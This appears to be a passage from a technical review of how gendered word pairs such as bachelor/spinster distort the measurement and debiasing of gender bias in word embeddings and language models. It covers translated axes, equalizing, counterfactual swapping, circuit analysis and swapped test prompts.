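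The formula gives more influence to pairs whose words are less alike, because the difference between two vectors of length 1 has a length of √(2 − 2 cos). A pair with a cosine of 0.2 contributes a difference vector twice as long as a pair with a cosine of 0.8. A bad translation often makes two words less alike, so a badly translated pair can count for more than a good one.

For Dutch, the researchers compared the scores of 23,758 words with people's ratings of how concrete the words were. A negative correlation means that more masculine words were more abstract, as in English.

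| Pairs used for the axis | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Man/woman, boy/girl, male/female, father/mother, brother/sister | −0.268 |
| The five English pairs, translated | +0.217 |
| *hij*/*zij* (he/she) only | +0.365 |
| *hem*/*haar* (him/her) only | +0.210 |
| *man*/*vrouw* (man/woman) only | +0.239 |
| *zoon*/*dochter* (son/daughter) only | +0.122 |
| *heer*/*dame* (gentleman/lady) only | −0.375 |

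Translating the English list directly into Dutch would have reversed the finding, mainly because *zij* means both "she" and "they", and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". The most "feminine" words on the *hij*/*zij* axis included the Dutch words for "we", "their" and "jointly", so the axis was largely separating singular from plural.

*Man*/*vrouw* failed for another reason. Its axis mixed gender with register, because Dutch speakers use *man* to address someone informally. The words at the masculine end of the axis included several for a fool.

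Guilbeault and Desikan say the Dutch result depended more on the choice of pairs than the English one did. The ambiguous pronouns explain much of this. The Dutch scores also came from a single static embedding, while the English result was an average over 12 models, which would tend to smooth out any one model's quirks.

The researchers chose the five replacement pairs before looking at any results, so the results could not have influenced their choice. Every Dutch axis that combined several unambiguous pairs also gave a negative correlation, from −0.148 to −0.339. But ambiguity can't fully explain the results, because *zoon*/*dochter* has no obvious second meaning and gives a correlation in the opposite direction.

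They advise researchers to check translated pairs for ambiguity before building an axis, and then to look at the words at its two extremes. This takes a few minutes and would have revealed the problem with *zij* immediately, but it is less useful for subtler mismatches. For example, the extremes of the five-pair Dutch axis included "bridesmaid" and "brunette" at one end and "commander" and "foreman" at the other, which could reflect stereotypes in the text, a difference in age and rank between the paired words, or both.

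### Five pairs or ten in Chinese

In Chinese, the correlation was −0.111 with five pairs and −0.193 with ten, so the share of variation that gender scores accounted for rose from about 1.2% to 3.7%.

The larger figure is not necessarily better, because one of the added pairs, *xiānsheng*/*nǚshì* (Mr/Ms), differs in more than gender. This pair gave −0.332 by itself, the strongest result of any single pair. But *xiānsheng* can also mean a teacher or master, and the words at the masculine end of that axis included "to write books" and "posthumous works". Part of the pair's link with abstraction therefore comes from scholarship.

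A mismatch in the original five pairs worked in the opposite direction. The Chinese words for "male" and "female" are common in medical writing, and the masculine end of their axis was mostly concrete terms for men's sexual health. Leaving that pair out changed the five-pair figure from −0.111 to −0.168.

The researchers also found negative correlations in Estonian (−0.124) and Persian (−0.194), neither of which has separate words for "he" and "she". The direction of the finding therefore seems fairly reliable, but its size depends on the list.

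### A century of Japanese

*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* used a separate embedding for each year from 1900 to 1998. Its 20 gendered pairs come from a modern dictionary for psychological text analysis, and the researchers dropped any word missing from even one yearly embedding. Words about work and politics moved towards the male words before 1945 and towards the female words afterwards, while words about the home showed no significant trend.

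The filter ensures that each word appeared every year, but not that its meaning stayed the same. In the pair *kare*/*kanojo* (he/she), for example, *kanojo* now also means "girlfriend", a sense that spread during the twentieth century. A constant mismatch between paired words would raise or lower every year's score without much effect on the trend, but a growing one could look like a change in attitudes. The scores for 18 occupations had a correlation of 0.364 with the share of women in those jobs, so they partly reflect actual employment, though much less closely than in English, where Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90.

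The researchers resampled their word lists 1,000 times for each year, but they acknowledge that this tests only the lists they chose and that other reasonable lists might give different results.

The Dutch pairs show how serious this limit can be. Four of the five pairs translated directly from English each gave a positive correlation when used alone, so most random draws from that list would probably have given one too. The wrong result would have looked stable, and only someone who knew that *haar* also means "hair" could have corrected it.

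## Treating paired words as interchangeable when correcting or testing models

An ambiguous pair such as *hij*/*zij* distorts a measurement but does not change the embedding. Researchers also use gendered pairs to edit embeddings and rewrite training text. Both methods make the paired words more alike, even if they are not equivalent.

### The equalize step

After taking their measurements, Bolukbasi and colleagues edited the word vectors in two steps. The first step, neutralizing, removes the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender axis and scales the rest to length 1. They applied it to every word except those they classed as gendered by definition. The second step, equalizing, applies to a list of 52 gendered pairs. It gives the two words in each pair opposite values on the gender axis and makes their vectors otherwise identical.

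For each pair, the calculation starts with the average of the two vectors, μ. Removing the part of μ that lies along the gender axis, μ_B, leaves ν. Each word's new vector is then:

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

Here w_B is the part of the word's original vector that lies along the axis. The first term, ν, is the same for both words. The fraction has length 1 and points towards the female end for one word and the male end for the other. The square root makes the new vector's length 1.

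In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) prove that the step works as intended, which the original paper did not do. A neutralized word e has no component along the gender axis, so its dot product with either new vector is e · ν. Since all the vectors have length 1, the squared distance from e to either word is 2 − 2(e · ν).

The invented three-dimensional embedding from earlier shows what this would do to bachelor/spinster. The table starts with vectors scaled to length 1 and uses an assumed gender axis built from man/woman.

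| Word | Gender | Pleasantness | Age | Cosine with "bitter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bachelor, before | −0.94 | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| spinster, before | 0.66 | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| bachelor, after | −0.92 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| spinster, after | 0.92 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

"Spinster" now has younger and more pleasant associations than before, while "bachelor" has older and slightly unpleasant ones. "Bitter" is now equally close to both. The formula averages the two words' associations regardless of which were fairer.

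Whether equalizing such a pair is an improvement depends on the use. A program that sorts job applications should not treat an unmarried woman as more bitter than an unmarried man, but a program that analyses novels would lose the information that calling a woman a spinster is usually unkind. "Spinster" would also take on half of the association that "bachelor" has with university degrees. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loss, noting that an equalized embedding no longer favours "to grandfather a regulation" over "to grandmother a regulation".

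Equalizing also hides the original mismatch from a researcher who checks bachelor/spinster in the edited embedding. The difference between the new vectors lies exactly along the gender axis, so every neutralized word now has a RIPA score of zero for this pair.

A skewed axis also causes a problem in the neutralize step. Suppose the axis comes from ten pairs that each have half the mismatch of bachelor/spinster. Part of the meaning of "bitter" then lies along the axis, and removing that part shifts this neutral word toward male, from 0 to −0.23 on the true gender dimension.

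According to Hall Maudslay and colleagues, the full procedure led to 68% fewer analogies that human judges considered stereotyped. They also tested it on 506 analogies that it should preserve, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". In embeddings trained on news articles, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 27.1% with the best version of the method, and on Wikipedia it rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. They conclude that the method removes too much gender information. The test does not separate the effects of neutralizing and equalizing. Neutralizing may account for more of the increase in errors, because equalizing makes the difference vectors of the listed pairs parallel, which should help with analogies.

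### Swapping words in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the text before training. Lu and colleagues proposed one version in their 2018 paper, *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. Their program swaps the words in 124 gendered pairs, including bachelor/spinster, in a copy of the text, then trains the embedding on both the original and the copy.

Augmentation has much the same effect as equalizing, except that the more common word has more influence. Suppose a text contains "bachelor" 900 times, 600 of them in the names of degrees, and "spinster" 100 times. "Bitter" appears near "bachelor" once and near "spinster" 20 times. After augmentation, each word occurs 1,000 times, and "bitter" appears near each of them 21 times. This appears to reduce the bias, since the share of uses of "spinster" near "bitter" falls from 20% to about 2%, but 60% of the uses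 of "spinster" now concern university degrees.

Three invented sentences show how individual swaps can go wrong.

| Original | After the swap | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| He finished his bachelor's degree in June. | She finished her spinster's degree in June. | Sense |
| The magazine named him the town's most eligible bachelor. | The magazine named her the town's most eligible spinster. | Connotation |
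| The groom, a 22-year-old bachelor, works at the bank. | The bride, a 22-year-old spinster, works at the bank. | Register |

The first result is nonsense, and the second is grammatical but sounds like a joke. Whether the third is acceptable depends on the kind of document. In a marriage register from 1950, "spinster" was the correct term for this bride, but in a newspaper report of the same wedding it would sound archaic or rude. A program with one rule for the pair will get one of these documents wrong. Labelling the parts of speech does not help, because "bachelor" is a noun in all three sentences.

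Augmentation is meant to add unfamiliar combinations to the training text, such as "she is a software developer", which was once less expected than "he is a software developer". A supporter of the method could defend "eligible spinster" on the same grounds. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to change the associations of "spinster". It is weaker if the aim is to change how a model treats women in general, because the swap puts a word that many readers consider insulting into sentences about women.

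### Adding names to the swaps

A program that swaps gendered pronouns and nouns but not names can produce mismatches, such as changing "Elizabeth … she … queen" to "Elizabeth … he … king". Lu and colleagues therefore added a rule that leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this rule can strengthen a stereotype. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the sentence stays the same in the swapped copy, so the embedding is trained on it twice.

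They solved this by swapping the names as well. They took the 2,500 most common names for each sex from United States Social Security records and matched them by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one sex. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, which people of both sexes use, while matching on sex alone could pair James with the much rarer Sybil. Another program identified which uses of words such as "Rose" and "Mark" were names.

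Their program also swaps the words in a randomly chosen half of the documents instead of copying the text. This keeps the text the same length and avoids an artificial pattern in which almost every word appears an even number of times.

In embeddings trained on news articles, swapping names in this way reduced the WEAT effect size for mathematics and arts from 1.32 to −0.19. On Wikipedia, it fell only from 1.64 to 1.05. Words that had leaned male or female before the change also formed less distinct clusters, and a measure of cluster purity fell by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia. But a classifier trained on some of the Wikipedia words could still identify the original lean of the others 88.9% of the time.

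Hall Maudslay and colleagues had doubts about the nouns on the list they inherited. They think swapping manager/manageress or murderer/murderess may be counterproductive, because it treats "manager" and "murderer" as words for men when people now use them for both sexes. Some words, such as "uterus", have no counterpart to swap.

### How often swaps go wrong

Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, checked 500 sentences from text altered by a simple word-swapping program and judged 22 of them (4.4%) incorrect. Most of the errors were mismatches between names and pronouns, such as a male baseball player who became "she". The low error rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare pairs. Pronouns and frequently used nouns account for most swaps, so a program could get every "bachelor" wrong without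 changing the overall rate much.

Gupta and colleagues were training a small version of GPT-2 to imitate the full model, and they imposed equivalence on the model's predictions as well as on its text. For each passage they obtained the full model's probabilities for the next word twice, once with the original text and once with the gendered words swapped. One of their ways to combine the two was to take the larger value for each possible word:

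z″ = max(z, z′)

Here z and z′ are the logarithms of the two probabilities. The program then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the pair list included bachelor/spinster, the small model would learn that any word likely to follow either noun can follow both.

To test the result, they had the model continue sentences about occupations, then divided the number of continuations that leaned towards the less frequent gender by the number that leaned towards the other. A ratio of 1 means an equal split. The average ratio was 0.49 with ordinary training, 0.57 with the combined probabilities, 0.75 with swapped text, and 0.90 with both. The models that did better on this test did not do better on an embedding association test or at classifying biographies by occupation.

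### Letting a language model choose the counterpart

In their December 2025 study, Görge and colleagues tried to make swaps more accurate by adding checks before and after each change. Their program works only from male to female words, because male words were more common in the text, and stops when the two are expected to balance. It proceeds in three stages:

1. It skips any sentence that contains a year between 1000 and 2029 or a word suggesting politics or history, such as "president", "war" or "died".
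2. For 80% of the swaps, a language model picks the replacement from a list of candidates, considering grammar, context, naturalness and sense. The program picks the other 20% at random for variety.
3. A language model compares the old and new sentences and rejects the new one if it is ungrammatical or factually wrong. For example, it should reject "The man is pregnant" as a replacement for "The lady is pregnant".

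These checks would probably catch "spinster's degree". "The town's most eligible spinster" is harder to catch because it is grammatical and states nothing false. A good language model might still reject it, since the instructions include a check for whether the sentence reads naturally and advise against archaic words and unusual combinations. But neither prompt includes a check for whether the old and new words express the same attitude. The team's word list omits both "bachelor" and "spinster", so the question did not arise for this pair.

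A team member judged 100 sentences under each method. Leaving a sentence unchanged counted as correct if changing it would have been a mistake.

| Method | Sentences changed | Gender imbalance (0 is equal) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.216 | – |
| Plain swapping | 190,000 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Swapping with a language model | 80,000 | 0.080 | 77% |

The improvement from 40% to 77% is too large to be explained by which 100 sentences the rater saw, although a second rater might have applied a different standard. The figure for plain swapping is much worse than the one from Gupta and colleagues, partly because Görge and colleagues also required the sentence to be factually correct and to suit its context. Their plain method picks replacements at random from a set of candidates, so its errors do not show how well a fixed list of pairs would do.

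Plain swapping changed more than twice as many sentences but left a larger imbalance, probably because it replaced too many male words with female ones. The text had about 592,000 male words and 235,000 female ones, so replacing half of the male words would leave roughly 296,000 male and 531,000 female.

### Why better text did not reliably produce better models

Görge and colleagues then gave three language models additional training on the altered text, from which they had also removed strongly stereotyped sentences. For comparison, they trained the same models on the unaltered text and on its gender-neutral rewrite. The table shows some of the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version, and 0.5 is ideal. BBQ tests for stereotyped answers to questions, and 0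 is ideal. The last two columns give the share of gendered words that were female in the model's completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a …".

| Additional training | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | Female share, "female" jobs | Female share, "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.112 | 71% | 21% |
| Unaltered text | 0.603 | 0.016 | 60% | 20% |
| Neutral text | 0.641 | 0.155 | 55% | 23% |
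| Plain swapping | 0.631 | 0.056 | 85% | 64% |
| Swapping with a language model | 0.625 | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

Both kinds of swapping seem to help on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ compared with the original model, but unaltered text helped more, so the improvement can't be attributed to swapping. Many earlier studies could have missed this because they compared their corrected model only with the original one. The effect of swapping is clearer in the job sentences, where checked swapping brought the stereotypically male jobs close to an even split but left the stereotypically female ones about as female as before. This makes sense because the method only turns men into women.

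Other explanations for the inconsistent benchmark results are at least as likely as mismatched pairs. The neutral text, which was not made by swapping male and female words, also gave inconsistent results. Görge and colleagues had already removed bachelor/spinster and many other poor pairs from their list. They also had only 18.7 million tokens of training text, a tiny amount compared with the models' original training text, and the benchmarks measure different things. Görge and colleagues did not isolate the effect of mismatched pairs, which would require training two copies of a model on texts that differed only in which pairs were swapped.

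### Is spinster a fact or a stereotype?

Some researchers try to correct a model by changing its internal workings. They usually want to remove stereotypes, such as the link between "nurse" and "she", while keeping definitions, such as the link between "sister" and "she". To do this, they need to separate words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered by stereotype.

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) presents 91,490 prompts that test whether a model handles factual and stereotypical gender separately. Each prompt describes someone and has an expected gendered answer. "The sister is nice, isn't" should lead to "she" because a sister is female by definition, while "The nurse is nice, isn't" leads to "she" only through a stereotype. Other prompts identify the person by a pronoun, a first name or a label such as "female person". The definitional nouns come from Bartl and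 Leavy's hand-made list, so bachelor, spinster, swain and nymph all count as factual gender.

They used 6,992 of the prompts to study two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. For each type of prompt they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections inside the model that is enough to reproduce most of its behaviour on the task. To find one, they compared each prompt with a version in which the person had the opposite gender, and gave the connection from component u to component v this score:

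score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ

The first bracket is how much the output of u changes between the two versions of the prompt. The rest measures how sensitive the model's answer is to a change at v, averaged over m steps between the swapped prompt z′ and the original z. A connection scores highly if changing the person's gender changes what passes through it and that change affects the answer. Veloso and Schütze kept the highest-scoring connections, adding more until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

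The circuits for facts and stereotypes shared many connections, and one could often perform the other's task. In Llama, the circuit for naming the gender of a stereotyped person, such as a nurse, fully reproduced the model's performance on prompts that used "he" or "she" instead.

Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since both tasks end in the same few answers and a model must have some way to produce "she" whatever the reason. The comparison prompts may add to the overlap, because they replaced a stereotyped word such as "nurse" with a word that is gendered by definition, such as "man". The search for the stereotype circuit therefore involved both kinds of word.

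### Disabling the neurons

In a more direct test, Veloso and Schütze identified the neurons, the smallest processing units in the model, that contributed most to stereotyped answers and set their output to zero. The table gives Llama's average probability for the expected answer, as a share of the combined probability of that answer, the opposite answer and a third option.

| Neurons disabled | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
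|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Top 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| Top 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| 50 chosen at random | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Top 50 among those found only with stereotyped prompts | 68.0% | 91.8% |

Disabling the top 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes but also damaged the model's knowledge of words such as "sister". The last row is the strongest evidence that the stereotypes and this knowledge are connected. Disabling neurons that mattered only for stereotypes had almost no effect, so the weakening came from neurons the model also used for facts. The connection is only partial, since stereotyped answers fell by about 21 percentage points and factual ones by about 12.

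The damage can be much worse. When Veloso and Schütze set 50 neurons in Olmo to their average output instead of zero, the factual figure fell from 90.1% to 57.5%, while the stereotyped figure fell only from 63.7% to 49.8%. This would have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that tested only stereotypes.

Words like "spinster" could contribute to the overlap. If a model links "spinster" with "she" partly through the stereotype of a prim old woman, a prompt classed as factual would activate parts of the model that handle stereotypes. One neuron in Olmo suggests that definitions and associations can mix. It makes "she", "her" and "woman" less likely and "spokesman" and "handsome" more likely, although "handsome" is not male by definition.

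Veloso and Schütze did not test this possibility or report results for individual words. It is unlikely to be the main explanation. "Spinster" is one of 49 female words on the factual list, most of which are ordinary family words, titles and jobs. The overlap also appeared with prompts that used only pronouns, which have no such connotations. A follow-up could analyze neutral pairs such as son/daughter separately from loaded pairs such as bachelor/spinster and swain/nymph. More overlap with stereotypes among the loaded pairs would suggest that they make the problem look worse than it is.

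### Swapping only pronouns, names or labels

Researchers also swap paired words in the prompts they use to test models. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, had a model complete the same sentence about a man and about a woman, then compared how toxic the two completions were:

toxicity bias = (1/n) Σ | t(male version) − t(female version) |

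Here t is a toxicity score from another program and n is the number of sentences. Their pairs included man/woman and uncle/aunt. If the formula included bachelor/spinster, contempt for unmarried women would count as bias against women in general. A researcher can avoid this by changing only a pronoun, a name or a gender label.

Pronouns are the safest words to swap in many sentences. Görge and colleagues give the example "The engineer said she would review the code", where only "she" has to change to "he" and the occupation stays the same. This is one reason swapping works better for gender than for religion or age, which writers seldom mention unless they matter to the sentence.

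Pronoun tests miss anything that depends on nouns. A model could treat "he" and "she" identically and still produce cruel stories about spinsters. Their results can also reflect a general preference for "he". In the tests by Veloso and Schütze, Llama gave "he" a probability of 55% after stereotypically male descriptions but "she" only 15% after stereotypically female ones.

First names let a researcher test a model without mentioning gender, which avoids the obvious cues that changed the results in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025). But names also suggest a person's age, class and ethnicity. Hall Maudslay and colleagues matched their names for frequency and sex, but not for these traits. A model may also process names differently from other gendered words. Veloso and Schütze used ten common names for each sex, and the circuits they found with names were the least able to do the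 other tasks. A model that passes a test with "John" and "Mary" might therefore still fail one with "uncle" and "aunt".

The third option is to keep the noun and change a label, as in "the male doctor" and "the female doctor". This avoids having to find two matching nouns, but it draws attention to gender. People tend to add such labels when they find the person's sex surprising, so "male nurse" sounds more natural than "female nurse". Answers to questions about gender labels can also change with word order. When Veloso and Schütze asked Olmo whether doctors are usually "men or women", the most likely answer was "male", but it was "women" when they wrote "women or men".

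With the label method, a researcher can replace "bachelor" and "spinster" with "unmarried man" and "unmarried woman". These phrases match in age, sense and register, so any difference in a model's response is much more likely to come from the person's sex. The researcher can then run the same test with "bachelor" and "spinster" to see how much the nouns add to that difference.
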